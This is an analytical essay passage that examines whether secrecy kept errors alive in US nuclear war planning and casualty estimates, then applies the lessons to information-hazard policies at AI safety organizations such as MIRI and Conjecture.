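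Congress asked for an independent review in a defense law for fiscal 2021, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories, paid for it. The reviewers needed classified information in the first phase to evaluate models of the particles that explosions and fires would release, but the second phase was unclassified. They did no modeling of their own and left out radioactive fallout, which was outside their assignment.

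The study found that many older ones had assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, more than countries now have. It proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It did not estimate the cooling or deaths from any of them, because too much remains uncertain about what would burn, how much soot the fires would make and how quickly rain would remove it. The study therefore doesn't show which side is right, but it identifies measurements that could narrow the disagreement, such as the amount of combustible material in modern cities and the soot from real fires.

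The United Nations is preparing a broader assessment, its first since 1988. According to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on December 24, 2024, to examine radiation and the effects of nuclear war on climate, health, farming and economies. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, reports that 144 countries, including China, voted in favor, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. The panel has 21 members, first met in September 2025 and is due to report in 2027. It was still working in November 2026, when Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) introduced a set of related papers.

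Masao Tomonaga, a doctor and Nagasaki survivor who is one of the panel's deputy chairs, told reporters after the first meeting that he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (Nation Thailand, *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*, 2025). The remark went well beyond what the National Academies had been willing to conclude three months earlier, and governments that opposed the panel could use it to question its neutrality.

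### How long the errors lasted

The Pentagon revised its 1974 estimate ten months after Schlesinger explained it to the Senate. This was unusually quick because he had attached his name to a specific number, the senators could keep calling him back, and the Pentagon already had a computer model it could rerun with different inputs. In a later letter to OTA's board, which Atomic Archive reproduces, senators writing for the Foreign Relations Committee said the panel's study had provided guidance that led to "substantially improved analyses." By contrast, the Joint Chiefs' casualty estimates of June 1961, with their three-day cutoff, stayed secret for 50 years.

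A later article, Scientific American's *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks*, noted that the Pentagon's only known public discussion of such casualties was the one in 1975. Even when the vulnerability of American missiles became an issue in the 1980 presidential campaign, nobody mentioned how many civilians an attack on them would kill.

Publicity has been much less effective for smoke. More than 40 years after the first warnings, Ross reported that the Pentagon's assessments were still limited to the "prompt military effects" of nuclear weapons, such as blast and local fallout. Some of the delay is due to the science, since researchers can't settle the question by changing one input in an existing model or running a full-scale experiment. But the uncertainty doesn't justify leaving the effect out, because analysts could have given a range. Fire damage also stayed out of the war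 plan for decades, although its physics was public.

The collapse of ordinary services is the clearest case of an omission that lasted even though it was publicly known. Drell and von Hippel complained about it in 1976. Three years later, OTA acknowledged in its summary that analysts had not yet properly formulated the questions about national recovery, let alone answered them. In 2025, the National Academies still counted social and economic effects among the most uncertain parts of the problem. The next year, NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warned that even a limited exchange could bring down food, water and power systems far from any explosion. Officials and their critics had both pointed out the omission but lacked a reliable way to calculate the effect, so secrecy can't explain why it lasted.

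### The missing target list

Outsiders have been much better at testing models of weapons' effects than at testing the choice of targets. For its 1979 report, OTA used attack patterns that it believed were "not very different" from what the real forces would produce (Atomic Archive's copy). NRDC had to make a similar judgment. Its range of 8 to 12 million deaths allowed for different winds, shelter and fallout, but not for the possibility that the real plan had different targets. If the planners had assigned more warheads to command posts in cities, the true figure could have been well above 12 million.

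The National Academies had the same difficulty estimating smoke, because the amount of soot depends on which cities burn. They recommended that the National Nuclear Security Administration convene experts to write more realistic scenarios.

OTA partly got around the problem by keeping its full review of executive branch estimates secret but publishing a summary that gave the main assumptions behind each range. Readers could see how the assumptions affected the estimates without learning what the United States planned to target. For example, estimated deaths from an attack on American silos rose from 1 percent to 3 percent of the population if one of the two 550-kiloton weapons at each silo exploded at the surface instead of in the air, and to 10 percent if both were three-megaton surface bursts.

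Such a summary would not have helped anyone find the duplication that troubled Kistiakowsky in 1960 and Butler in 1991. NRDC could show that 1,300 warheads were enough to destroy most of Russia's nuclear forces, which was a reason to ask why the United States had more than 7,000. But only someone who read the actual list could learn whether the planners had aimed four warheads at a factory that needed one.

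## Did secrecy keep the errors alive?

The SIOP was secret and many of its faults lasted for decades, but it doesn't follow that they lasted because it was secret. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. Secrecy kept competent people from seeing the plan.
2. The plan contained errors, not only choices that other people disliked.
3. The people who were kept out would have found the errors.
4. Finding the errors would have led officials to correct them.
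5. No other cause would have preserved the errors anyway.

All five have to be true. If a reader thinks each is 80 percent likely and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). They also have to hold for the same fault, so the argument could succeed for duplicate targeting and fail for fire damage.

### Who could not see the plan

Secrecy kept competent people out, including members of Congress, GAO's auditors and, after August 1961, the civilian contractors who had taken part in war games. But some skilled people had access. Kistiakowsky, Kaysen and Enthoven were civilians who knew a good deal about the early plans, and officers from every service helped write them. Hardly anyone with access was both independent of the services and free to criticize the plans in public. Specialists in subjects the planners did not study, such as fire,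 were also missing.

Secrecy discouraged even people who could have contributed without seeing the plan. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of science, wrote *Restricted Data* (2021), a history of US nuclear secrecy. He told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (D'Agostino 2021) that even scholars tend to say too much is secret for them to discuss a president's authority to use nuclear weapons, although a lot of information is public. He thinks this habit has left decisions to a very small group and affected the size of the stockpile and the strategies for using it. He may be right, but that effect is very hard to measure.

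People with clearances could be isolated too. Wellerstein found that few of them had any practice looking for what outsiders already knew. In *Working with Secrets*, a page of excerpts collected by the Los Alamos Study Group, a young weapons designer at Los Alamos complained in about 1990 that nobody reviewed his group's work and that his colleagues mistook the physics of 1955 for the state of the art. He was unhappy and hoped to leave, and he designed weapons rather than choosing targets. But the target planners had a similar problem in the 1960s, when civil defense contractors were discussing models of fire spread at annual meetings while the staff in Omaha still counted only blast damage.

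### Errors and choices

It is fair to call something an error if the planners would have had to admit it given their own aims. The fallout check for SIOP-62 was clearly an error by this test, and Power did not defend it. It was also an error to assume that several aircraft would fail independently when bad weather would stop them all. General Shoup's objection to attacking communist countries that were not at war with the United States was not about an error in this sense, because no calculation could have settled it.

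Whether some other faults count as errors depends on how officials used the results. Ignoring fire was harmless when they were promising to destroy a target, but it was a serious mistake when they were estimating civilian deaths. The three-day cutoff in the 1961 casualty figures was harmless only to readers who knew about it.

Overkill was partly an error and partly a choice. Planners who accidentally duplicated a strike had wasted a weapon by their own standards. But if an official knowingly assigned a fourth weapon to gain a few more points of assurance, critics could only say that he wanted too much certainty. The plan therefore contained errors, but fewer than its critics' complaints suggest. Keeping a bad choice secret is also harmful, but the harm is that people who would have objected never get the chance to withhold consent, rather than that an error goes uncorrected.

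### Would other people have found the errors?

Skilled newcomers usually found something wrong quickly. Kistiakowsky needed three days in Omaha, and Butler judged the plan within three months. In a 2018 interview, Mecklin's *Daniel Ellsberg on dismantling the doomsday machine*, Ellsberg said that people with access to the plans had for decades reacted as he did in 1961: "Ye gods, we can do better than this." The surviving record probably exaggerates this pattern, since a visitor who found nothing wrong had little reason to write about it.

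Outsiders can also miss an error that is in plain view, as they did when the US government badly overestimated the Soviet economy. *After the Fall* describes this case in a historical appendix to the 1997 report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, which Congress created and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan chaired. The CIA had made its estimates public by 1959, so any economist could have challenged them. But in 1990 the official handbook still put the Soviet economy at 52 percent of the size of the American one, while the president's chief economist thought it was about a third. The appendix concludes that secrecy is "not to be overblamed," because economists in general had failed to notice that the Soviet economy was stagnating.

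This is an imperfect test of openness because, according to the same appendix, the data and methods behind the early estimates stayed secret, and outsiders could see only the results. The appendix also suggests that more outside criticism would have helped. A few outsiders came closer to the truth, including the Swedish economist Anders Åslund, who compared the Soviet Union to Argentina, Mexico or Portugal.

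The commission's other example is the Gaither Report, a Top Secret study of American defenses that went to Eisenhower in November 1957. About 100 people had worked on it, but few were economists. The report measured Soviet strength by adding investment in heavy industry to military spending, and its growth figures implied that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one in 1998. Outside economists might well have objected to that method. But a detailed account of the report in the *Washington Post* that December spread the false belief that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. Eisenhower had reason to doubt this because he had seen secret photographs from spy planes. Readers saw the alarming conclusion but not the photographs, so the partial leak made the public less well informed.

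For the SIOP, then, cleared outsiders would probably have found the duplicate targets and the mistakes in arithmetic, but not the danger from smoke.

### From finding a fault to correcting it

The table compares six faults in the war plans and in official estimates of deaths and damage.

| Fault | Early critics | Did the public know then? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout check counted one explosion per aim point | The services and regional commanders, by 1961 | No | The Joint Chiefs changed the method for SIOP-63 |
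| Damage rules ignored fire | Burke, Kistiakowsky and Gates's office, 1960 | No | Planners still ignored fire in 2004 |
| Too many weapons per target | Burke and Kistiakowsky, 1960 | No | Deep cuts came only in the late 1980s and early 1990s |
| Casualty count stopped after 72 hours | Kaysen, 1961 | No | No known correction |
| Estimate of deaths from an attack on US missile silos was too low | Senators and the Office of Technology Assessment, 1974–75 | Yes | The Pentagon revised it within ten months |
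| Estimates ignored smoke from burning cities | University scientists, 1983 | Yes | The Pentagon's assessments still omitted it in 2025 |

Officials corrected one secret fault and one public fault fairly quickly, and left other faults of both kinds uncorrected for decades. Six cases are too few for statistics, but they show that secrecy alone doesn't determine whether an error lasts.

The events of 1960 and 1961 are the hardest to reconcile with the argument that secrecy kept the errors alive. Insiders with access and skill named the main faults within months of seeing the first plan, but most of the faults survived. Among these critics, Kistiakowsky still recommended putting SIOP-62 into effect, Burke thought the Joint Chiefs were justified in approving it, and McNamara's aides advised him to accept SIOP-63 and make changes later. They seem to have preferred a flawed plan to none, and to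 have expected the next version to be better.

A defender of the argument can answer that private criticism is easy to ignore. Power could tell the Joint Chiefs that the existing guidance was good enough, and Kistiakowsky could hardly take a Top Secret dispute to the newspapers. Schlesinger could not ignore criticism as easily in 1974, because senators had heard his estimate and could keep asking about it. The Pentagon's revision of that estimate is the best evidence that outside criticism can succeed where inside criticism fails.

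But the Pentagon only had to change an estimate, and nobody had to give up a weapon or a target. The new figures also did not stop the policy Schlesinger had been defending, and the war plan built on his guidance for limited nuclear options took effect about six months later.

Exposure can do more than that when the subject is a single program. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) describes Timberwind, a secret Pentagon project to develop a nuclear-powered rocket. The *New York Times* revealed it on the front page on April 3, 1991, and the government soon declassified the project and then ended it. The newsletter doesn't show how much the publicity contributed to the cancellation. A rocket project is also much easier to cancel than a war plan, which the military has to replace.

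Publicity can even push policy toward more weapons. In a discussion of the book *Restricted Data* in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), the historian Michael Falcone took an example from the book. Once Americans learned that their country might build a hydrogen bomb, President Truman could hardly refuse to approve it, because the public wanted to stay ahead. Ellsberg recalled to Mecklin, with disappointment, that about 87 percent of Americans had supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, but that many of them must have voted for Reagan in 1984 because they cared more about other things. Some of the people who were kept from seeing the SIOP might therefore have approved of it, or might not have cared enough to change it.

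### What else could have preserved the errors

Admiral Johnson blamed overkill on service budgets and prestige, which explain a good deal. Ellsberg blames the size of the later arsenal on the services' shares of the budget, contractors' profits and jobs in all 50 states. The direction of the mistakes fits this explanation. Pessimistic estimates of the odds of delivery and damage rules that counted only blast raised the number of weapons required, and the faulty fallout check made a large attack look more acceptable. Random mistakes would have lowered the requirement about as often as they raised it.

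But self-interest doesn't explain everything. Power relaxed two pessimistic assumptions even though SAC's representative wanted to keep them. And the Navy had asked the planners to count fire thirty years before Colley, an admiral, stopped the research on it in 1991.

Eden's organizational frames explain the fire omission better, because officials with no weapons budget to defend also thought mainly about blast. If habit was the main cause, publicity alone might not have ended the omission. Frames explain overkill much less well, because Burke, Kistiakowsky and officers who worked alongside Power's staff saw that problem immediately.

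Presidents and secretaries of defense could order changes but often did not press for them. What Eisenhower heard in November 1960 frightened him, but Gates still approved the plan a week later. McNamara disliked the destructiveness of the early plans, but Burr found that he did not try to restructure the SIOP systematically after the 1962 revision. McNamara later explained that he could have cut the attack back to a suitable size in a crisis. In an afterword called *When the Leaders Are the Problem*, Ellsberg argued that the most dangerous national security practices generally reflect the priorities of top officials, such as getting reelected or avoiding blame for past actions. This seems too harsh an explanation of McNamara's conduct, since he also had to worry about a rebellion by the Joint Chiefs.

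The cases where leaders did press are better evidence that leaders matter. The review that Cheney and Powell ordered in 1989 changed the targeting guidance significantly while the plan was still secret. Leaders can also reduce secrecy. Hazel O'Leary, Secretary of Energy from 1993 to 1997, released a complete list of American nuclear tests and disclosed how much weapons-grade plutonium the government held, along with much else. Steven Aftergood, who writes Secrecy News, concluded that choosing a leader committed to openness does more than rewriting the rules. But O'Leary's openness did not last, because her successors behaved more like her predecessors.

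The planners could also fairly say that they were following orders. According to Burr, the guidance for SIOP-63 called for a 90 percent damage expectancy against nuclear forces and "significant damage" to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. A plan that met those standards would have been enormously destructive even if the planners had made no arithmetic errors. They assigned so many weapons because of the guidance, but that doesn't explain why nobody changed it. The Joint Chiefs had written it in secret, and few people outside the military could have asked them to justify the last 10 percent of damage.

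### How a clearance changes the way people listen

Budgets, habits, cautious leaders and demanding orders can preserve mistakes in an open organization too. Secrecy also gives the people who know the secrets a reason to discount the views of anyone who doesn't.

Ellsberg described this effect to Kissinger in late 1968, shortly before Kissinger entered the government. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints the conversation from his memoir *Secrets*. Kissinger was about to receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above Top Secret. Ellsberg predicted that he would first be exhilarated by the new information, and then feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without it. After about two weeks he would get used to having it and begin to think everyone without it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that secret information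 is often wrong and leaves out a great deal.

In the meantime, Ellsberg warned, Kissinger would find it very hard to learn from people without clearances. Whenever one of them gave him advice, he would have to ask himself whether they would say the same thing if they knew what he knew. The question is reasonable, but answering it is so tiring that people with clearances eventually stop listening. They also have to hide what they know, so they start thinking about what they want the other person to believe instead of whether that person is right.

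Ellsberg had held such clearances and said he had seen the effect in his superiors, his colleagues and himself. But his account is one man's memory, published decades later. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, tested a related idea in three experiments on foreign policy decisions. People gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. They judged government documents to be of higher quality when the documents were supposedly secret. They also thought better of other people's decisions when these were based on secret information. The experiments support Ellsberg's warning about overvaluing secrets, but they did not test his claim that officials with clearances stop listening to critics.

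Moynihan's *Chairman's Foreword* gives an example of public evidence that officials may have undervalued. In spring 1960 the social scientist Lloyd Free asked 1,000 Cubans to rate their lives in the past, present and future, and found overwhelming support for Fidel Castro. US government agencies received the results, but a year later the United States backed an invasion at the Bay of Pigs that was supposed to set off a popular uprising and did not. Moynihan suspected that the survey would have had more influence if it had been secret. He may be right, though officials set on the invasion could have ignored a secret survey too.

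Power similarly dismissed Kistiakowsky's conclusions about the SIOP by questioning his knowledge of the planners' procedures, even though Kistiakowsky had a clearance. An outsider who had never seen the plan would have found that objection much harder to answer. Secrecy can therefore make people less likely to find an error, and less likely to correct it when a critic does find it.

### A cause or a condition?

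In his reply to Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, the historian Wellerstein wrote that he found it hard to separate the large-scale effects of secrecy from those of other social and historical forces. He also found that many officials inside the system shared the outsiders' concerns, so secrecy had not simply made insiders unable to see a problem.

Two episodes come close to separating the causes. In 1974 and 1975 the Pentagon still had an interest in a low casualty estimate, but it changed the calculation after outsiders examined it. From 1989 to 1991 the war plan stayed secret, but the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs pressed for changes and got them. These cases suggest that either outside review or pressure from senior officials could be enough to correct faults, and that faults were most likely to last when the plan had neither. The comparison is rough, because an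 estimate is easier to change than a plan and the Cold War was ending during the later review.

Secrecy helped the other causes preserve the errors. It kept Congress from scrutinizing SAC's weapons requests and outside experts from scrutinizing the omission of fire damage. A president who did nothing about the plan faced no political consequences, because voters did not know what was in it. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy argued more generally that excessive secrecy leaves policymakers poorly informed and the government unaccountable. It described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public cannot know.

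Secrecy had a more direct effect in a few cases. After Power had his hand-game records destroyed, nobody could use them to correct the plan, and the same was true of the Pentagon study that Morse described. But for most of the SIOP's faults, secrecy is better described as protecting other causes than as a cause itself.

The commission did not object to all secrecy. According to the *Vice Chairman's Foreword*, only good judgment can distinguish regulation that serves a legitimate purpose from regulation that doesn't. This is sensible, but it leaves open whose judgment should count. In the SIOP's case, the people who decided what to withhold were often those whose work a reader might have criticized. The commission's main recommendation was a law to govern classification. Twenty years later, a witness told Congress that most of the commission's proposals had never been carried out, according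 to testimony published by Unredacted.

### Would openness have helped the Soviet Union?

Publishing the whole plan would have been reckless, because Soviet forces could have used its routes, timing and weak points. Publication might also have made a crisis more dangerous. Burr notes that Soviet generals said in later interviews that they had consistently feared an American first strike and so wanted a preemptive option of their own. The SIOP contained a preemptive option, so reading it would probably not have reassured them.

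Joshua Rovner, a scholar of international security, argues in *The Blessings of Secrecy* (2020) that advisers are more candid in private, and that leaders accept bad news more readily when it won't damage them politically. He adds that secrecy can help rival countries keep a conflict from escalating. The history of the SIOP partly supports him. Kistiakowsky and Burke were blunt in their private memoranda, and Eisenhower took the criticism seriously. But secrecy did not guarantee candor. The paper that the Joint Chiefs sent McNamara in June 1961 left out a comparison of American and Soviet damage that was in their internal version. Rovner was also writing mainly about intelligence agencies, and he thinks that in a democracy the burden of proof is on people who want secrecy.

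A country might even strengthen deterrence by being more open about its forces. ProgressiveHub's *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security, says analyst Matt Korda* quotes Korda arguing that the United States has a force that could survive an attack and retaliate, and should say so clearly to reassure its allies. His argument is more convincing now than it would have been in 1961, when more than half of the SIOP force could not have launched on fifteen minutes' warning. Publishing that weakness might have tempted an attacker.

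Officials who decide whether to release a fact also face unequal risks. Wellerstein pointed out to D'Agostino that one technical detail usually does the public little good but could, at worst, help a hostile state or a terrorist, and nobody can make it secret again. Each refusal may be reasonable, but after thousands of them the public can no longer follow the subject.

These are good arguments against publishing routes, timing and weak points, but they don't justify keeping the plan from people with clearances who could have checked it. A few more cleared reviewers would have added some risk of a leak, but this would have helped Soviet air defense only if a leak occurred. The arguments are also weak for casualty totals, since a high estimate of Soviet deaths would hardly have encouraged Moscow to attack.

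### What remains of the claim

Secrecy helped preserve the SIOP's faults by reducing the number of independent people who could find a mistake and by making the critics who found one easier to ignore. It did not cause most of the faults, and it would not have preserved them without budgets, habits, orders and inattention. If more outsiders with clearances had reviewed the plan, some faults that a calculation could expose, such as duplicate targeting and the three-day casualty count, would probably have been corrected sooner, though nobody can say how much sooner. Such a review might have helped with fire damage, but it would have made no difference on smoke before the 1980s.

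## Information hazards: telling protection from shielding

People who withhold information may be protecting others from harm, or they may be shielding their own work from criticism. AI safety researchers usually mean the first when they call a result an "information hazard." Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined the term as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, was cataloging the ways this can happen and did not weigh them against the benefits of openness. Four of his types matter most for weapons and AI:

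- Data hazard: specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- Idea hazard: the general idea is enough, because a capable developer can work out the details.
- Attention hazard: the facts are already public, but pointing to the most harmful ones saves an attacker the search.
- Enemy hazard: the information makes an enemy stronger, as the SIOP's bomber routes would have.

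His full list is much broader and includes the risks that a rival firm will obtain a company's intellectual property and that embarrassing facts will come out. He even notes that the police learning a criminal's whereabouts is an information hazard from the criminal's point of view. So a fact can be hazardous to the person hiding it even when everyone else would benefit from knowing it.

It therefore helps to distinguish dangerous information from state secrets, trade secrets and embarrassing information, which people often confuse with it. A state secret is information that a government has decided to restrict, whether or not it is dangerous. For example, the genomes of Ebola and smallpox are public, while the Pentagon was still withholding the number of aim points in SIOP-63 nearly fifty years later. A trade secret is valuable to its owner because competitors don't have it. Embarrassing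 information damages the reputation of the person or organization it concerns.

One document can be commercially valuable, dangerous and embarrassing at once. A memo on a faster way to train AI models could be worth money to a rival and dangerous in the hands of a careless developer. If it also mentions that the company skipped a safety test, it is embarrassing too. The company can then truthfully give the danger as its reason for hiding the whole memo.

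Bostrom warned that policies restricting information "have often served special interests." But he also cited a study of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that members voiced less dissent after the Fed began publishing detailed transcripts of their meetings. Some privacy can therefore encourage criticism among insiders, though it doesn't help outside critics.

### When any one holder can publish

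If several people have the same information and any of them can publish it, the one who is most optimistic about publishing decides for all of them. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that when each person acts on their own judgment, the group acts more often than it should, even if everyone cares only about the common good. Publication is an especially bad case because nobody can undo it.

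Suppose five laboratories have discovered the same technique, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging whether it is safe to publish. The table shows how often the group makes each kind of mistake under three rules.

| Rule | A harmful result gets out | A safe result stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any laboratory may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
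| All five must agree to publish | 0.001% | 41% |

The 41 percent in the first row comes from the formula the SIOP planners used when they aimed several weapons at one place and needed only one to arrive. Similarly, only one laboratory has to publish for the information to get out, so a laboratory that wants to publish should ask why the other four haven't. Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" to discourage people from acting alone in such situations.

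The argument supports restraint by individuals, but it doesn't show that secrecy is the better policy for the group. A rule that gives every holder a veto suppresses safe results as often as a rule that lets any one holder publish releases harmful ones. A vote does much better than either rule if the voters' mistakes are independent. If all five laboratories hired people with the same training and worries, they might all make the same mistake.

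The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without permission have often done good. It adds that *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) concedes that history does not clearly support its principle. The principle also assumes good motives, but the officers who held the SIOP had budgets and reputations at stake, and a norm against acting alone would have protected those along with the bomber routes. Ellsberg was a unilateralist in this sense because he planned to publish the nuclear papers he had copied, and whether that would have been a mistake depends on which pages he would have released.

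### MIRI's undisclosed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that for many years worked on the theory of how to make very capable AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In November 2018 it announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of its results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default."

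MIRI's main reason was that nobody could predict which insights about safety would also help people build more powerful AI. MIRI could not tell whether its own work would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds, tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing something like it would be harmless. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning.

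The second reason was that some researchers had been avoiding whole lines of thought because they had not yet checked whether the ideas were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could tell their colleagues about an idea first and worry about its dangers only if they wanted to publish. MIRI also thought that its early ideas were too confused to help others much, and that explaining them would take time away from research.

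MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting, raising money and getting criticism from visiting scholars would be harder, and other people might waste effort rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Axios called the policy the most extreme reaction it had yet seen to the question of how open researchers should be about potentially dangerous work (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

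Two years later, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, said in its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the main project had "largely failed." Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure, since most speculative research fails. But outside critics might have found a flaw in the theory sooner, or at least helped Soares work out what had gone wrong. Outsiders also can't judge whether the ideas were ever dangerous enough to hide. MIRI published other work but warned that it was not representative of its research as a whole.

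The policy also made it hard for donors to evaluate MIRI. In a discussion under *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's projects and their costs. For any project too dangerous to describe, the reader wanted at least the hours spent and the general type of work. A count of hours seems unlikely to have helped anyone build a dangerous AI system. A MIRI employee replied that people overestimate how much MIRI withheld because of danger, and that it had other reasons for not publishing full lists. In the employee's personal opinion, an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced "(essentially) nothing."

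### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture, an AI startup that did safety research, published a more detailed set of rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The rules covered only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, and explicitly excluded "PR hazards." Every project was secret, private or public. Only named individuals could know about a secret project, while named groups could know about a private one. Each restricted project had a document listing who knew about it and which parts they could share more widely.

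The company justified these limits with arithmetic. If each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is only a 21 percent chance that all 30 will. Even at 99 percent each, the chance is 74 percent. This is a good argument for telling fewer people, but it doesn't help decide which facts deserve to be secret.

Some of Conjecture's rules resemble those for the SIOP. The default was "need to know," and employees outside the secret projects ideally would not know how many there were. Conjecture also told staff to share restricted information by word of mouth rather than in writing, which makes leaks less likely but leaves later reviewers little to read. But employees who were asked directly were supposed to admit that they were following a policy of hiding information and explain why. If Ellsberg is right about the JSCP, the Joint Chiefs did not admit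 to the Secretary of Defense that they had such a policy.

The policy made it much easier to create a secret than to release one. Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and the "infohazard coordinator," the head of the company, had to justify any refusal. Making private information public required the agreement of every member of the project and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company. This rule guards well against the unilateralist's curse, but it gives the most cautious member a veto. The policy brought in outsiders only when someone wanted to publish, so nobody outside the company had to confirm that a secret project was dangerous. A later version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, kept the same person as coordinator, with other executives next in line.

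Conjecture's first examples of dangerous information were code, techniques and theories for training AI models faster. Any AI company would want to keep these from its competitors. Conjecture may have been entirely sincere, but an outsider couldn't tell from the list whether the company was protecting the world or its business.

Secrecy can also lead to duplicated work. Conjecture listed avoiding redundant projects as a reason to share information, but under its rules only the coordinator could see every project and notice an overlap. Two organizations with similar rules might never find out that they were pursuing the same dead end.

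Holding secrets can also bring status. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that in a culture of secrecy "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status," which gives insiders a personal reason to defend secrecy. Ellsberg had warned Kissinger about a similar effect. Conjecture tried to prevent this by stating that access was no sign of social status and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. Saying so probably helps a little, but employees can still guess that the people with the most secrets are close to the most important work.

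### Proposals for an outside check

Several more recent proposals would make it harder for the holder of a secret to be the only judge of its danger. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes one for RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats and emerging technologies. Researchers rate the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales, and a grid converts the two ratings into one of four levels, from no risk to critical risk. Researchers can publish low-risk work in full. They may continue high-risk work without publishing its methods or data, and in rare cases the center may stop a project. An independent review entity oversees the process because the framework relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fail.

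*Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the AI industry group Frontier Model Forum, sorts information from tests of biological risk into what the public may see, what only trusted experts may see and what should stay private. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this won't create an information or attention hazard. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to disclose information, whereas Rovner, who defends some government secrecy, would put it on those who want to keep information secret.

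*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, let researchers keep some evidence secret but give them less credit when they do. Authors would list every safety claim in a paper and the evidence needed to evaluate it. If they asked to show some of that evidence only to reviewers, a confidential panel would check whether it really was too sensitive to publish. Authors could include claims in the most restricted tier as background, but could not rely on them to conclude that a model was safe enough to release.

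Publishing research lets critics check it but doesn't guarantee that they will. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten published papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was small, and one person coded all the papers. Navaie proposes a code of practice that includes a procedure for ruling on claims that something is too hazardous to publish.

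### Three questions to ask about a secret

These proposals mostly concern who should decide. The history of the SIOP suggests three questions for the decision itself:

1. What could an adversary do with this item?
2. Who loses the power to object if it stays hidden?
3. Can the holder split it and release the harmless part?

The first question identifies what secrecy protects, and the second identifies whom it might shut out. The third often removes the need to choose between them. The table applies all three to items from the war plan as they stood in 1961.

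| Item | Use to the Soviet Union | Who could not object | Part that was safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected deaths | Propaganda | Congress, voters, neutral countries | The total and its assumptions, without a list of cities |
| Number of aim points | A clue to how many weapons the planners expected to fail | Congress, budget analysts | Possibly a rounded figure |
| Bomber routes | Shooting down bombers | Almost nobody | Average losses, for cleared reviewers only |
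| Method for computing damage | Some help in strengthening buildings | Fire scientists, engineers | The formulas and the list of effects counted |
| Delegation of launch authority | Choosing which headquarters to attack | Congress, voters, a new president's staff | Possibly the fact that it existed |

The death toll and the bombers' routes are the easy cases. The government could have published the death toll, along with assumptions such as the three-day cutoff. The routes had to stay secret, but a few independent reviewers needed to see them because the planners' estimates of how many bombers would get through depended on them.

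The method for computing damage is the best example of something planners could have published while protecting the sensitive details. The physics was already public, so the secrets were the inputs, such as the reliability of a particular missile or the strength of a particular bunker. Planners could have withheld those and still disclosed that they counted blast and ignored fire. An American fire scientist could then have objected to the omission the same week. Soviet engineers might have strengthened some factory walls in response, but they could not have rebuilt thousands of factories quickly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop about estimating the dangers of AI, includes a similar suggestion from participants that the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its numbers, which can be more sensitive.

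The test gives no clear answer on whether the number of aim points should have been kept from the public. The number reveals little by itself, but anyone who also knew the size of the force could work out that there were about three weapons per aim point. From that ratio, a Soviet analyst might have concluded that the Americans expected many of their weapons to fail, while a senator might have concluded that the Americans had too many weapons. No division of the information into public and secret parts could have given the ratio to the senator without also giving it to the analyst. But the senator could have received it in a closed session, and by 2009 the Soviet analyst no longer mattered.

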